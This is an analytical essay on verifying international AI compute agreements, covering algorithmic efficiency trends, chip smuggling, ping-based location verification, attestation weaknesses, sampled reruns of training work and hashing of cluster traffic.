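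Users can also let a model work longer on each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten times more computation to run a model is worth roughly 10 to 100 times more computation in training. Within limits, the owner of a model trained below a threshold could therefore make up for some of the missing training. Running models also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year.

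Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that anyone who needs a great deal of computation per answer may still need a large cluster, which monitors could already be watching. This is a fair reply for a model that becomes dangerous only with heavy use, but not for one that is dangerous in ordinary use. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer who hides a training run can then copy the finished model, whereas a country that hides a nuclear test still has to make the material for every bomb.

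### A requirement that falls with research

Physics largely determines how big a bomb test must be to prove a new thermonuclear weapon. Seismologists have lowered their detection limit from the five kilotons of the Geneva plan to a few hundred tonnes. Over the same period, the tests that mattered most to the National Research Council stayed at several kilotons. Better computers help weapons designers, and the nuclear powers now maintain their arsenals without explosions, but they still can't rely on a design that is far from those they have tested.

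With AI, the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, while a small data centre remains as hard to recognise as before. Researchers disagree widely about the rate:

| Source | How much less computation the same ability needs after a year |
|---|---|
| Study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times less |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times less |
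| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times less, with a range from 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times less, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60 times less |

The first figure comes from a 2024 paper cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The second is the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the third is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the evidence shoddy because developers rarely publish how much computation they used and tests go out of date quickly. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how fast later developers reach a level others have already reached. A reply to that post calls 60 an overestimate but 3 too low.

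The rate makes a large difference to how long a threshold stays useful. Suppose that an ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and therefore a 32-megawatt site for 90 days. With the same chips, it would come within reach of smaller sites after these times:

| Yearly reduction | Until a 10-megawatt site is enough | Until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 months | 6.6 years |
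| 3 times | 13 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 2 years |
| 60 times | 3 months | 13 months |

Small sites may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for a fixed budget of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight. This is only partly reassuring, since a hidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be a million times larger and should keep more of the gains. The underlying experiments also stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to larger runs.

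Some of the reductions in training computation come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities using 3 per cent of the training computation. If an agreement stopped the training of larger models, hidden developers would eventually run out of better ones to imitate.

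The computation used in the largest training runs is growing too, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would fall further behind the leaders every year. Like the growing stock of chips, this growth reduces the threat from a rival who wants a lead, but not from a model that becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, for example once it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. An agreement that halted the largest runs would also stop the growth that keeps small developers behind.

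Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such efficiency gains that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, though it still recommends computation thresholds as one of several controls. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research that makes training more efficient, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Barnett thinks this might work because few people can advance the field, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. It would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. He also considers progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. Once someone publishes a method, anyone can download it, as with DeCSS.

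## Whether a chip's location can be verified from a distance

Satellites can miss a small data centre, and installing a power meter requires the owner's permission, so regulators would also like to track the chips themselves. The need is pressing for the United States, because smugglers evade its export controls by buying AI chips in countries where the sale is legal and sending them on to China. A leading proposal is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from near the server.

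### How many chips reach China

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner why smuggling is fairly easy. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where American police have little chance to intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

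The known smuggling routes vary. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. Some went to universities, and others travelled through Southeast Asia.

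By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had the computing power of one H100, they would fill 14 of the 32,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the total, but they have to assume how much of the trade is undiscovered. For example, 50,000 known smuggled chips would imply a total of 100,000 if half of the trade is hidden, and 500,000 if nine-tenths of it is.

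Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to deny that such diversion happened. On 1 December 2026 he told members of Congress that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to a transcript quoted in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). The headline overstates what he said, because he does not concede in the quoted words that Nvidia itself sold the chips illegally.

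The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional visits to foreign buyers to enforce export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS's resources are so limited that stopping chip smuggling has proved almost impossible. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. These devices can show where a crate goes, but they are much less useful for locating the chips a year later, after someone has unpacked, installed and perhaps resold them.

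### Timing a reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how timing could help. A check works roughly as follows:

1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
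3. The landmark notes the time that has passed and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. A central server converts the time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the chip's registered location.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

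maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A round trip of 4 milliseconds therefore means that the signer is at most about 400 km of cable from the landmark. The distance on a map is usually shorter, because cables seldom run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to the maximum. If several landmarks time the same chip, each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the signer must be where all the circles overlap.

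To catch smuggling, regulators only need to establish that a chip is not in China. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to establish this if the landmark is in the same city as the chip's registered location. The distances are rough map distances to the nearest point of mainland China or the island province of Hainan.

| City | Distance to China | Slowest acceptable reply, if signals travel by fibre | Slowest acceptable reply, if they travel by radio |
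|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Tokyo | 1,080 km | 10.8 milliseconds | 7.2 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

The last column assumes an owner who can afford a chain of radio relays or laser links between satellites, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A regulator should use that column if it suspects a government. Within a city, a message and its reply often take a millisecond or two over the ordinary internet, plus the time for signing. Chips in Singapore and Tokyo could therefore pass the test easily, but a chip in Taipei might fail without having moved, unless it signs very quickly and the landmark is close by.

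IAPS compared timing with more familiar ways of locating a device. Satellite navigation can be accurate to within 3 metres, but anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and they may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Mobile phone masts and wifi routers can place a device within 50 to 500 metres, but their signals are also insecure. Timing gives a position only to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method, but is much harder to falsify. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

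### Delays, shortcuts and silence

An owner can always make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but that does not help a smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Singapore. The two cities are about 2,600 km apart, so relaying a message to Shenzhen and back by fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, which is too long to pass. A radio relay could take as little as 17 milliseconds, which would pass the test in the table's fibre column but fail the stricter one.

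Adding delay helps a chip's owner more when the regulator wants to know exactly where the chip is. To narrow the area further than the speed of light allows, programs estimate the likely distance from how long messages usually take on the internet, including detours and congestion. The owner can shift this estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks and not to others. The owner could also send replies over dark fibre (spare cable that carries no other traffic), so that they arrive faster than usual and the chip seems closer than it is.

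A regulator who relies only on the speed of light avoids both tricks, but can only place the chip within a larger area. IAPS therefore treats keeping chips out of forbidden countries as a separate and easier problem than locating them anywhere in the world. It thinks location verification for the easier problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the harder problem still has unresolved difficulties.

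A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Chips that train a model need fast connections to each other, but not to the internet. A landmark cannot calculate a distance without a reply. The regulator can only treat the silence as suspicious, and needs a registry of chips to know which ones should have answered. Lawfully owned chips also go silent when they break, sit in storage or run on networks kept off the internet for security. If a million chips were registered and 1 per cent of the lawful ones missed each check, investigators would have about 10,000 innocent cases to sort through each time. Seismologists can detect a test without a reply from the tester, whereas a landmark needs one sent over a connection that the chip's owner controls.

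### The key and the chip

The speed of light limits how far away the signing key can be, but a fast reply does not prove that the key is still inside an AI chip. Suppose an owner copies the key to a cheap computer in Singapore and ships the chip to Shenzhen. The computer can reply from the registered address within a millisecond, with a valid signature, so a more accurate clock or a nearer landmark would not expose the fraud.

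Only the chip's own security stops the owner, who has the chip, from extracting the key. The method therefore relies partly on a physical limit, as the detection of nuclear tests does, because no owner can make a signal travel faster than light. But it also relies, like copy protection, on a secret inside a device that its opponent can take apart. The designers also have to put the key in the processor itself. If it were in a separate component on the circuit board, a smuggler could leave that component behind and take the processor.

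If every chip has its own key, the fraud is harder to repeat than DVD copying, because a smuggler would have to extract thousands of keys. However, a flaw in a shared design might make each extraction cheap. If extraction cost only $1,000 per chip, as in an earlier invented example, the smuggler could probably pass the expense on to the buyer.

In 2026, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposed getting round this weakness by identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and an owner cannot copy these differences to another computer as easily as a key. In small-scale tests, the method recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

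A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a method will work on millions of chips. A method that makes 100 identifications without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 3 per cent, since a method with that rate would pass such a test about once in 20 attempts. Among a million chips, that rate would mean 30,000 mistakes. Recognising a chip is also easier than detecting an owner's attempt to imitate one.

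Fingerprinting would also have to be fast for the timing check to work. If taking a fingerprint lasted several seconds, an owner could have the chip in Shenzhen produce it and send the result through Singapore, because the extra 26 milliseconds would hardly show. The landmark would need to check some part of the fingerprint that only the right chip can produce almost instantly. If engineers can achieve this on a large scale, copying a chip's key would no longer be enough to fake its location, but the owner could still disconnect the chip.

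### Pings compared with inspections

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of whether location checks would help enforce export controls. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite navigation, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

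One paper judged methods of verifying a chip's location by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. In a video inspection, for example, the regulator sees only what the owner's camera shows.

The researchers then compared the costs of the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is plausible, since a server can check thousands of chips at little extra cost, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site. But more scenarios cannot correct an assumption that all of them share, and nobody has yet measured how often real smugglers would defeat a ping. If copying keys became cheap, the smugglers'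 chips would pass every ping, and physical inspections might be the only way to discover that they were missing.

CSET drew a more cautious conclusion than the simulations might suggest. It expected pings to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warned that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Smugglers could pay to circumvent or undermine the system, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how many of them the extra cost would deter. Inspectors would also have to follow up the leads that pings produce.

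Accuracy is another limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is closer than that to Singapore, so a ping might not show which of the two countries a chip is in. This hardly matters for checking whether a chip is in China. It would matter for an international agreement that required every large cluster to stay at a registered address, because the owner could move chips to a secret building across town and the ping might not reveal it.

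CSET recommends letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria at first, then deciding after a trial period whether to make one compulsory. A single body would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, so that a middleman could not leave a sale unreported. CSET would also have an independent organisation run the servers, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

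Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly offers regulators a choice of methods. They could introduce each one within about a year, probably sooner than manufacturers could build new locks into their chips.

Critics also argue that a chip's location reveals little about who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might provide cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The critics are right, because even a ping that located the chip exactly would not distinguish these uses. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them.

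The US government has responded to that problem with other rules. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that since November 2026 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules are meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the export controls. A ping can show that a chip sold to a data centre in Johor Bahru has not gone to Shenzhen, but it cannot replace a check on who is renting the chips.

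### The comparison with the Clipper chip

Foreign governments had begun to object to location reporting before any law required it of American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, or hidden ways for others to gain access.

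A few days later, in August, Nvidia published a blog post against back doors and kill switches. The company compared proposals for built-in controls to the Clipper chip of the 1990s. It argued that such controls would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, replied that a location check does not read data or disable anything.

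The reply is right about data. Clipper let the police listen to calls, whereas a location check reveals only which key signed a response and how long the response took. The landmarks need only public keys, which a thief could not use to read anything or forge a response. Part of Nvidia's objection still applies to the registry, because a list of where all the advanced chips are would interest spies and saboteurs, as Clipper's key database would have.

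A location check alone does not disable a chip. But IAPS, which supports location checks, also discusses "region locking", in which a chip would stop or slow down if its location could not be confirmed. It compares this to printers that reject cartridges from another region. A location check could therefore become part of a kill switch, and nobody can rule out that a later government would add the rest. Nvidia's warning is reasonable as a political prediction, though it does not describe how the check itself works.

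Clipper's poor sales are only weakly relevant, because buyers of leading AI chips have few alternatives, at least until Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers can compete. Clipper's technical flaw is more relevant, because users could use its encryption without the police access, and a smuggler who copied a key could similarly use an AI chip without the location check.

Nvidia's argument about trust is the strongest part of the comparison with the Clipper chip. China's summons suggests that foreign buyers could come to distrust American AI chips as Clipper's critics distrusted its secret cipher. It is hard to tell whether the Chinese regulator mainly feared surveillance or mainly wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Publishing the design and letting an independent organisation run the servers might reassure a cautious buyer, but it would do little to persuade a government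 that wanted a reason to reject the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether such technical controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Four months after its blog post, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

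Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, while the US government was scrutinising its compliance with export controls. It said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the system estimates locations from data reported by the servers and from communication delays. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

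Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors. That undermines the objection that tracking cannot work on a large scale, although it is only about half a per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips Epoch AI has counted. Tracking chips whose owners install the software willingly is also much easier than finding chips whose owners are hiding them. A smuggler would never install it on a diverted chip, so the tool can help catch smuggling only if Nvidia or BIS compares the chips sending data with the chips each customer bought, and asks about the rest. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

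Nvidia's position has changed less than it seems. The 2025 post had distinguished built-in controls from optional software under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence is software that customers run. But a company that must run it to keep buying chips has little choice. Some sellers do not mind. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval. He was more worried that the new export rules would vilify a whole region and slow sales to honest buyers.

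### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, that version would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The requirement would apply only as far as practicable, using methods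 feasible when the act takes effect.

This wording gives the Commerce Department a lot of freedom. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company statements and location pings among the options, and describes a ping when a processor comes online as the toughest. The department could therefore carry out the act without requiring pings, but if it accepted company statements, it would be relying on the companies it was supposed to check.

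Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the bill allows a year for a requirement that should come sooner, and that it mentions "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at short notice. Rehman is right to object to predictable visits, because an inspector at an approved data centre is mainly looking for missing chips, and an owner with enough warning could borrow others to fill the gaps. Checking each chip's serial number or signature would make this harder.

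Nvidia is a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade association that opposed the bill. In its March 2026 objections, the association also called the tracking requirements new and untested. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, was the sponsor who revealed Nvidia's more favourable private view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Foster is not a neutral witness, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the company's announcement about Fleet Intelligence later that month makes his account more credible, since Nvidia can evidently collect locations from willing customers. Neither his account nor the announcement establishes whether a determined smuggler could extract the keys from its chips.

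Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that the annual defence bill might include three measures on chips, and Newsroom America named the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills under consideration. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval they needed.

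The most prominent of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation from sale to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was one of the bills under discussion in November. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so inclusion in that bill would give the act a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, which will determine whether the act is included and how much freedom it leaves the Commerce Department.

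## Whether a chip can be trusted to report its own work

A ping can show roughly where a chip is, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The easiest way to find out would be to have the chip report what it is running. Some server chips can already do this through attestation, which companies use to check machines they rent. Under an AI agreement, however, the chip would belong to the party under suspicion, which might want it to report something false. Several proposals therefore rely less on the chip and more on repeating samples of its work or recording the data that enter and leave the building.

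### What a signed report proves

On Nvidia's H100, Ansari explains, attestation starts from secret keys fused onto the chip at manufacture. A check works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer sets a private key inside the chip and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It also measures the software by computing a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint because any change to the software changes it.
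3. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the report, sends a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report and signs it with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

A valid report proves that someone with the private key signed those hashes after receiving the random number. To conclude that the chip is running the approved software, the verifier has to assume that the key never left the chip and that the chip measured its software correctly. The verifier also has to trust that the manufacturer never certified a key for use outside a chip.

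Even an accurate report may reveal little about the work, because a standard training program has the same hash whether it trains a permitted model or a forbidden one. The report also has to cover the data and settings. Confidential computing, which combines attestation with encryption, can do this. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that two rivals could agree on a program and run it on data that one of them keeps secret, using hashes to show that nobody had swapped the data.

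Ansari considers scale the main limitation, because the H100's confidential computing does not cover work spread over several chips, and leading training runs use thousands. This limitation may be temporary. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia advertises its newer Blackwell chips as supporting confidential computing in large clusters with little loss of speed.

### When the owner is the suspect

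In 2025 researchers with physical access and modest equipment extracted such keys, or defeated the protection around them, on current server hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes a report that virtually every cloud service uses this kind of protection.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia also did not intend the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

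This position is defensible for a product that protects customers. A company that rents a server worries mostly about hackers and other customers, who reach the machine over a network. The cloud provider could attack the chip physically, but it would risk its business to steal one customer's data, and its guards keep most other people out. Under an AI agreement, however, the chip's owner is the party being checked. The owner employs the guards, can enter the building at any time, and can take chips to its own laboratory.

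The consequences of a stolen key also differ. A customer may lose confidential data, while a monitor receives false reports with valid signatures and has no sign that anything is wrong. The companies behind AACS, the copy protection on high-definition discs, could revoke leaked keys because attackers made them public. A government that had extracted a key would keep it secret, so the manufacturer would not know which key to revoke.

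If every chip has its own key, the cost of attacking each chip separately might deter the owner of a large cluster, as with the locks discussed earlier. Ansari therefore gives attestation two ratings, judging that engineers could soon build on the commercial versions but that a version that could withstand a state with physical access still needs research.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

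The idea of checking the work itself goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal named after a language model. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could undermine a chip's attestation. The proposal therefore uses the chip's records but adds inspections and recalculation:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and takes a snapshot of the weights (the numbers that make up the model) in its memory. It records a hash of the snapshot, and the owner stores the snapshot itself.
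2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to supply a transcript that leads to that snapshot. The inspectors choose a few intervals, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

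The comparison has to allow for small differences, because hardware noise makes even identical training runs drift apart. If W is the set of weights the owner reported and W′ the set the inspectors obtained, the interval passes if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two and ε is an agreed tolerance. The reruns would take place on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so that the inspectors would learn the verdict without seeing the data.

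The snapshots let inspectors check the declared transcripts against what the chip computed. An undeclared training run on a monitored chip would leave hashes that match no declared transcript. But the firmware that takes the snapshots runs on a chip the owner holds. Shavit points out that Nvidia used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining. That precedent is discouraging, because miners found ways around the limit. The inspections are meant to compensate for this weakness, since most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are hard to hide.

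Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes H100s that each save a snapshot every ten days on average.

| Size of the training run | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
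| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave snapshots on more chips. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check the world for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Roughly 20 million chips now exist. Checking that many for runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take more than 4,500 inspectors, assuming the same speed per chip.

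The proposal is a design, and its central test is unfinished. Researchers had already forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the rerun test, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. A government might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. But it helps the inspectors that the owner has to commit to a transcript before knowing how they will test it.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell which jobs involve an AI model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

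### How many pieces to rerun

Sampling makes reruns affordable, and the calculation is the same as in the search for altered chips. If a share f of the declared work is false and inspectors rerun n random pieces, their chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

| Pieces rerun | 10 per cent false | 1 per cent false | 0.1 per cent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.8% | 26.0% | 3.0% |
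| 300 | almost 100% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95.0% |

If a fraction f of the pieces have false records, inspectors must rerun about 3 ÷ f pieces, chosen at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much work there is in total. Suppose the owner of the 32,000-chip cluster declares a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and divides the record into a million pieces of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each. The owner secretly uses 1 per cent of the computation, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, to train something else and invents records for those pieces. Inspectors who rerun 300 pieces have a 95 per cent chance of discovering this. The reruns take 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of the declared work, which 29 H100s could do in a month.

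The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false piece. If a good forgery passes half the time, the share of pieces that a rerun would expose falls to 0.5 per cent, and 300 reruns have a 78 per cent chance of catching the owner. Honest pieces can also fail. If a hardware fault spoiled one honest piece in 10,000, a check of 3,000 pieces would raise at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time.

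A more basic limit is that inspectors can only sample work that the owner has declared. If the owner trains a forbidden model on chips that appear in no record, all the declared pieces may be genuine, and inspectors would then detect nothing however many they sampled. Finding hidden sites and missing chips is a separate task. To detect undeclared work on known chips, Shavit relies on the snapshots, and therefore partly on the firmware.

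### Recording traffic at the boundary

To be useful to anyone outside its cluster, a model has to leave the cluster or send out answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a device that records this traffic without relying on the AI chips. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world would pass through the device, which would hash the contents of all messages and send only the hashes to the monitor. The owner would store the messages. The monitor could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching messages, in a separate secure facility, and show that the declared work generates them.

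The device contains processors from both sides, so neither has to trust the other's. The monitor's processor computes the hashes, and the owner's forwards them at regular intervals so that the monitor's hardware cannot leak secrets through their timing. Optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's processor sends. The owner can then confirm that only correct hashes leave the building, and the monitor can confirm that they arrive unaltered.

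Network messages also contain some random values, and either side could hide information in them if it chose them alone. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Some hidden channels remain. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose partly at random among likely ones. An owner could use these choices to carry a secret message. Even if the monitor reruns the work, small numerical differences leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden capacity is

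200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits a second,

or 40 megabits. A model of one terabyte, which is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, could leave in 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or a little over two days. By comparison, pretending that hardware had failed at chosen moments would carry only about a thousand bits a day. Reruns that matched the original exactly would close most of the larger channel.

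The design also does little against secret work with a very small result, such as a yes or no from an experiment. It fails if data can leave the cluster another way, such as by radio, through the power cables or on a device in someone's pocket, so guards would have to watch the building. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much, although other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed.

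### Where to repeat the work

Recorded hashes are useful only if the two sides have somewhere to examine the data behind them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and secure together. The owner would reveal the data there, and the centre's computers would check it against the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules, release the verdict and delete the data.

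The hashes could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, but then a stolen key would again be a problem. The alternative is purpose-built verification hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues argue that this hardware is easier to trust because it does a narrow job. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced AI chip without destroying it, whereas rival states could jointly make the simpler parts for verification hardware in older factories. The researchers think this equipment might take only months to develop and install, compared with several years for new features on AI chips.

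They also describe a way to stop an owner from using a forbidden model before anyone has checked it. Special hardware would encrypt each finished model with one key from the owner and one from the monitor, and the monitor would release its key only after the model passed the check. This would answer Daley's objection that monitors may not discover a run until the developer has copied the result, but only if the owner could not bypass the encryption.

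Harack and colleagues knew of no existing system that did all this. They judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The neutral data centre may be the hardest part, because it would hold the secrets of several states, and the researchers doubted that any civilian AI data centre could resist a capable government's hackers.

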